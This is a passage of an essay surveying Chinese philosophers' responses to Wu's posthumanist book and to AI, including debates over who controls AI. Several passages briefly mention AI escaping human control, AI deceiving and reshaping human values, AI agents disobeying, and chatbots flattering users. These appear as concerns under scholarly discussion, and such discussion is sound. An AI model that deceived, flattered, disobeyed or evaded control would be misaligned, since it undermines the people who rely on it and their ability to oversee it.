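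Lawyers assign responsibility more directly. TechNode (2020) reports that Wang Rong, a researcher at the internal think tank of the technology company Tencent, wanted Chinese privacy policy to follow the European Union's GDPR more closely. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Wang Rong classed Tencent and Alibaba as processors, which favors Tencent because controllers carry most of the duties. Even so, a citizen with a wrong code would at least know whom to sue. This depends on separating purpose from execution, and the line between them may be blurred in practice. Wu's concept allows for such a line but doesn't specify where to draw it.

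A scandal in Zhengzhou illustrates this more clearly. In June 2022, officials there gave red health codes to more than 1,300 customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits. Some of these customers had planned to come to the city and demand their money. The city's discipline inspectors later punished five officials. Technopolitics helps explain why the abuse was so easy, since a tool that could confine the infectious could also confine protesters. But the inspectors needed only the old idea of abuse of office to identify the culprits. Someone with Wu's concept in mind might have done more good before the system went into use in 2020, by asking for a log of every manual colour change and a quick way to appeal.

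### Who is in control

Cugurullo (2026), a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, takes a Marxist approach to the question of responsibility in *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Chinese translation. He criticises the widespread belief that AI is escaping human control, which he thinks rests on treating AI as a person with a will of its own. He argues that humanity never had control of AI, because a few powerful stakeholders decide undemocratically how it is made and spread. In his view, talk of "humanity" losing control hides their role. He wants citizens to be able to steer AI's development or stop it from the outset.

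Wu is open to this objection. If a software company, a mayor, a phone and the Earth are all actors, a reader can easily forget how much they differ in power. Latour's followers reply that they show how some actors become powerful, by tracing the many others who depend on them. Someone could trace Alibaba's power in this way, but would still have to add that such power needs public consent. Wu could answer the objection with an argument from the debate over the word "Anthropocene". People who prefer "Capitalocene" complain that "Anthropocene" blames all of humankind for what a few owners did, which is Cugurullo's complaint applied to the climate. Wu clearly knows this argument, since he put both names in the title of his 2022 article, but it is unclear whether he would apply it to AI companies.

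Cugurullo's position has a gap, because a company can have sole power over whether to build and release a system and still fail to make it behave as intended. A society can therefore suffer from both concentrated ownership and loss of technical control.

The university's profile of Wu contains no proposal for governing AI, although he leads its team on the subject. The closest it comes is his advice on schooling, which involves human and non-human actors changing one another. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue of Southeast University go further in their article *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*. They warn of "reverse value alignment", in which AI reshapes human values, beginning with deception and ending in a kind of colonisation, and they propose treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance. This is a strange response to the danger they describe, because it grants equal standing to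 the AI they fear will colonise humans. Wu's concept doesn't commit him to their remedy, because an actor in Latour's sense need not be a subject.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His demand assumes that people can stand apart from a technology and direct it. Wu's concept gives reason to doubt this, because the people in charge rely on AI for some of what they know and are themselves changed by using it. Control is therefore likely to be difficult, though that doesn't justify giving it up. Cugurullo would ask which humans should have control, and of Burnham's four items, independent checks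 would do most to help outsiders find out who has it.

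## How Chinese readers and philosophers have responded

Searches up to December 2026 found no review, launch event, interview, prize or academic citation for *Goodbye Homo Sapiens*, and no rating on Douban, the Chinese book-review site. Search engines cover Douban, WeChat and the Chinese journal databases poorly, so readers may well have discussed the book there without these searches finding it.

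The only Chinese comment found on Wu is about his lecturing. In a newspaper profile, *姜宇辉：在践行中找到人生的意义* (2024), Jiang Yuhui, a philosopher of film and games, praised Wu and Lan Jiang of Nanjing University for making difficult texts interesting and readable. Jiang Yuhui said that perhaps 20 people read a paper, while 200 come to a lecture and 20,000 watch it online. The praise comes from a colleague, since Jiang Yuhui teaches in the school at ECNU where Wu is dean. The figures are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right for Wu, most of Wu's audience knows him from videos.

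Chinese philosophers have argued a good deal about the book's thesis, but mostly without referring to Wu, and several of them wrote before the book came out.

### Has a posthuman age begun?

Wei and Ma, two philosophers in Xi'an, contradict the thesis most directly, although they don't name Wu. In an article submitted in May 2025 and published in June 2026, they deny that the posthuman age has arrived. They use "cyborg" broadly and count someone who relies on a smartphone as a weak one. They say cyborg life in this sense began with the virtual world Second Life in 2003, spread with the smartphone and is now entering a stage of close cooperation with AI. They argue that none of this has fundamentally changed people's daily lives.

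They argue that every technological age has a dominant family of devices, and that today's is still the smartphone and its platforms. New inventions reach the public through it and lose much of their novelty in the process. The Rabbit R1, a pocket AI assistant sold from 2024, borrowed so much from phone design that it did little more than a phone's voice assistant. Robotaxis in Beijing and Wuhan met safety and privacy concerns and organised resistance from taxi drivers, and did not replace human drivers even there. Later news supports them on robotaxis. Tong Shijun (2026), in *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻*, cites an article by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who reported that China stopped issuing new self-driving licences after robotaxis jammed traffic in Wuhan in April 2026.

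The Rabbit R1 is much weaker evidence. Its failure suggests that few people wanted a second gadget, but the same AI can still change their lives through the phone they already own. Wei and Ma say that a person who writes with generative AI is no longer the absolute master of the process but one module in it. That sounds like a big change in at least one everyday activity. They draw on Latour to describe it, as Wu does in his paper on schooling.

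That paper also contains a possible reply. If parents change what they spend and worry about because of the job market they expect in 2035, machines that nobody has built yet are already altering family life. Wu's article on health codes similarly concerned an app on phones people already had. These examples don't prove that a new age has begun, but they suggest that the number of new devices is a poor measure of whether one has.

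Wei and Ma also argue on philosophical grounds that people do not really live in virtual worlds, and that AI systems are not subjects because they run on instructions and serve human purposes. They give the example of programs that imitate a dead relative, where the illusion breaks when the conversation calls for a white lie or for smoothing over an awkward moment. This example will become outdated, because better training can teach programs tact. The point about purposes is more durable, since even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 answered a question that people had chosen. Wu can accept that point, though, because Latour's actors need not be subjects.

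Wu would find Wei and Ma's complaint about scholarship harder to dismiss. They accuse colleagues of attaching "post-" and "age" to each new technology to look original, and they single out the metaverse as an idea that never got beyond a grand vision. Wu put the singularity in a title in 2021 and the metaverse in another in 2023. Wei and Ma also assume that anyone who announces a posthuman age is optimistic about technology, but that hardly describes Wu, who wrote about frightened parents.

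They most want to protect an authentic self (本己), which they think people surrender to their devices. Their remedy is to slow down, with help from nostalgic styles such as Frutiger Aero, the glossy look that Microsoft and Apple favoured between 2000 and 2012. They call the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's appeal to silence empty and powerless, but it isn't obvious that nostalgic design will do more. A Lacanian would reject their premise, since on Lacan's theory nobody had a whole and authentic self to lose.

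### Caesar, Brutus and ChatGPT

The authentic self is also central to *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件*, an attack on ChatGPT by Xu Yingjin (2023), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xu calls ChatGPT a combination of two older techniques, the chatbot and deep learning, with no real scientific innovation, and predicts that this approach cannot keep improving. He does not mention Wu, but if he is right, the AI of the time gave people little reason to revise their view of themselves.

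To test ChatGPT's grasp of psychology, Xu asked it on 17 February 2023 to write the last exchange between Brutus and Caesar in the style of Shakespeare. He was looking for self-deception in Sartre's sense, in which people hide their freedom from themselves. In the first attempt, Brutus was a tool of forces beyond his control and, though a pagan Roman, hoped that Caesar's soul would find peace in heaven. Asked separately why the historical Brutus killed Caesar, ChatGPT gave the textbook political explanation, which it had not used in the scene.

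Xu then supplied a secret motive, that both men loved the same woman. ChatGPT's Brutus announced that his love had gone beyond state and politics. In Xu's own version, Brutus insists that the murder has nothing to do with her and rants about Cleopatra instead, and his anger gives him away. Xu's scene is better, but he set the task, wrote the rival entry and judged the contest, and one session with one program is a small sample.

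He predicted that later versions would fail too. He argued that because deep learning trains on short passages, a system could not relate distant sentences in a long novel, or read a new novel and list its characters and their relations. Current models routinely do this with whole novels. They can also search the web for recent events, whereas the ChatGPT of early 2023 had almost no information about events after 2021. The Riemann proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, refutes the claim that the approach would stop improving. Wei and Ma, who are not AI enthusiasts, now say that AI writing can match human literary work so closely that readers struggle to tell them apart in technique or content.

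Xu's account of the technology was unreliable even in 2023. He compares a neural network to a foreigner at the Shaolin temple who shares no language with his teacher and guesses at each move until the teacher smiles. But the training procedure calculates which way to adjust each connection, so the network isn't guessing blindly. Language models also learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text, which needs no human labels. And recombining known parts can produce an invention, as it did with Gutenberg's press.

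Xu's other objections have lasted better because they concern ChatGPT's effect on its users. He takes from Heidegger the idea of *das Man*, the anonymous "they" whose opinions people repeat instead of forming their own. He argues that ChatGPT would strengthen it for four reasons: raters in Kenya earning less than two dollars an hour have no time for unusual answers, the company's political leanings enter the training, the data come from the past, and the program flatters users by adapting to what each one likes to hear. Xu writes that if ChatGPT had existed in Ptolemy's day, it might have marked Copernicus wrong forever.

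A machine's success in mathematics doesn't show that it can challenge accepted opinion. Mathematicians already wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and could check Claude's by computer, while Copernicus had to persuade astronomers that they were wrong about the arrangement of the heavens. 第一财经's *复旦大学教授张军平：AI时代人类需守住三种能力* (2026) reports that Zhang Junping, a computer scientist at Fudan, still holds that AI output is statistical and cannot express individuality. In the same talk, Zhang credits AlphaGo with moves found in no human game record. A system can depart from custom when it has a score to aim at, as in Go, but there is no such score for an unpopular opinion.

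In a companion article, *ChatGPT 时代我们的“脸面”何在* (2023), Xu adds that the training data hide who contributed which piece of knowledge. He fears that this will damage scientific creativity, because research has depended on scientists putting their names and reputations behind their ideas. His concern is about human motives, and better models could make the problem worse.

Xu also denies that ChatGPT has a self, which he thinks requires a body that can act, a mind that joins knowledge, feeling and will, and at least a dim sense of its own limits. A system's ability to produce proofs or novels doesn't show whether it has these. No reply from Wu was found, but one could be drawn from Lacan, whose theory holds that people normally speak in borrowed words. Xu could accept that and still insist that a person, unlike a chatbot, can notice the borrowing and refuse to continue.

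### Empowered or dethroned

Wang Xingfu, Xu's colleague at Fudan, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same software in May 2023. He does not name Wu either, but he comes closest to agreeing with him. Wang argues that earlier inventions took people into space or let them rearrange atoms but did not change thinking. In his view, human civilisation has rested on the brain of Homo sapiens combined with natural language, and GPT moves language and reasoning onto machines that lack the brain's limits. He therefore speaks of a posthuman civilisation, and asks whether AI empowers (赋能) human beings or dethrones them (罢黜).

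Wei, Ma and Xu all care whether AI is a subject. Wang thinks this question will no longer matter if a system can do everything people can and more, and that the important question then will be whether it escapes human control. He says its developers cannot explain how its abilities emerge, so they cannot guarantee that it will always obey. This worry has become more practical as AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. According to 吕 (2026), in *学者论道AI浪潮*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, warned at a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI is more dangerous when it does the wrong thing than when it says the wrong thing.

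Wang considers two responses. One is to stop the technology in time, as in Walter Benjamin's image of cutting a burning fuse before the spark reaches the explosive. The other, slower remedy comes from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who argues that the people who will have to live with a technology should share in designing it. Wang thinks the choice depends on how close one judges the danger to be.

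A posthumanist could reply that humanity never held a supreme position to lose. This addresses the wounded pride in Wang's question but not the fear, because a patient on a ventilator needs it to respond to human control whether or not humans rank above machines. Wu does not resolve the question of control in his known writings. Feenberg's proposal would suit technopolitics well, since it involves the people affected while engineers are still deciding how a system will work.

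Tong, a philosopher at Wu's university, gives a humanist answer that does not depend on people outperforming machines. In the lecture that 吕 reports, he does not mention Wu, but he distinguishes what people do, what they have and what they are. AI may expand what people do and have, while they may lose what they are if they let it make the decisions that shape their lives. He would keep AI as an assistant, or at most an agent acting for someone, and never a master. This gives people a reason to think for themselves even when a program is faster. Barad's idea of intra-action, which Wu adopts, raises the difficulty that a pupil taught by an AI tutor may not be able to tell which thoughts are the pupil's own. Tong could answer that this is also true of a pupil with a human teacher, who can still take responsibility for a choice.

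### Facts and definitions

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, such as how far robotaxis have spread, whether readers can tell AI dialogue from a playwright's, and how often AI agents disobey. Whether human nature is changing is also partly a factual question, and Chinese scholars disagree about it. Han held in 2019 that AI and gene editing were already changing it. The sociologist Zhao Dingxin (2026), in *智人性与加速问题*, proposes that Homo sapiens has five traits it can no more shed than a tiger can live on plants. One is that people are naturally small-group animals, which creates constant strain in large societies. Zhao wants philosophy and social science to start from these traits. His abstract does not mention Wu.

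If Zhao is right, that weakens the claim that human beings have no fixed essence. Humanism would still be open to challenge, because a fondness for small groups doesn't give human beings a special rank. No reply by Wu was found, but he could accept Zhao's traits as biology and still deny that they make human beings the measure of value.

Other disagreements come from the word "posthuman". Wei and Ma accept it as a name for a way of thinking about how people and technology develop together, which they find in Donna Haraway, Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti. They object to "posthuman age" because it implies that this development is complete. Wang says his usage is more radical than Braidotti's. She mainly means a change in values away from human-centredness, while he means a civilisation that runs on AI and data, so a reader could accept one view and reject the other.

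Li and Wang showed in 2020 how much the word can cover. Their abstract, which does not name Wu, pairs the society of automated industry with anthropocentrism, the cyborg society with transhumanism, and the singularity society with belief in a technological singularity. Evidence for one of these societies is not evidence for the others, since a country with many automated factories may have few cyborgs. No reply by Wu to this division was found either.

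Hu Yong, who wrote the essay on the transhuman and the posthuman in *Twenty-First Century*, expects both movements to end in alienation, according to the editors' afterword to the journal's June 2023 issue. The word "alienation" usually implies that people have a true nature from which they can become estranged. Critical posthumanists deny that such a nature exists, and for Lacan people become subjects in the first place through alienation in language, so more news about robots won't settle the disagreement.

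Wu's wording affects which critics he has to answer. His 2018 title used 后人类纪, which names an epoch, and Wei and Ma's evidence counts against that description. His 2024 subtitle instead uses 境况, "condition". If that means only that the humanist picture has become untenable, the slow spread of robotaxis is irrelevant, and Tong's defence of the first-person standpoint matters much more. Wei and Ma's claim is not purely factual either, because a count of devices can't settle how much change in daily life would be "fundamental".
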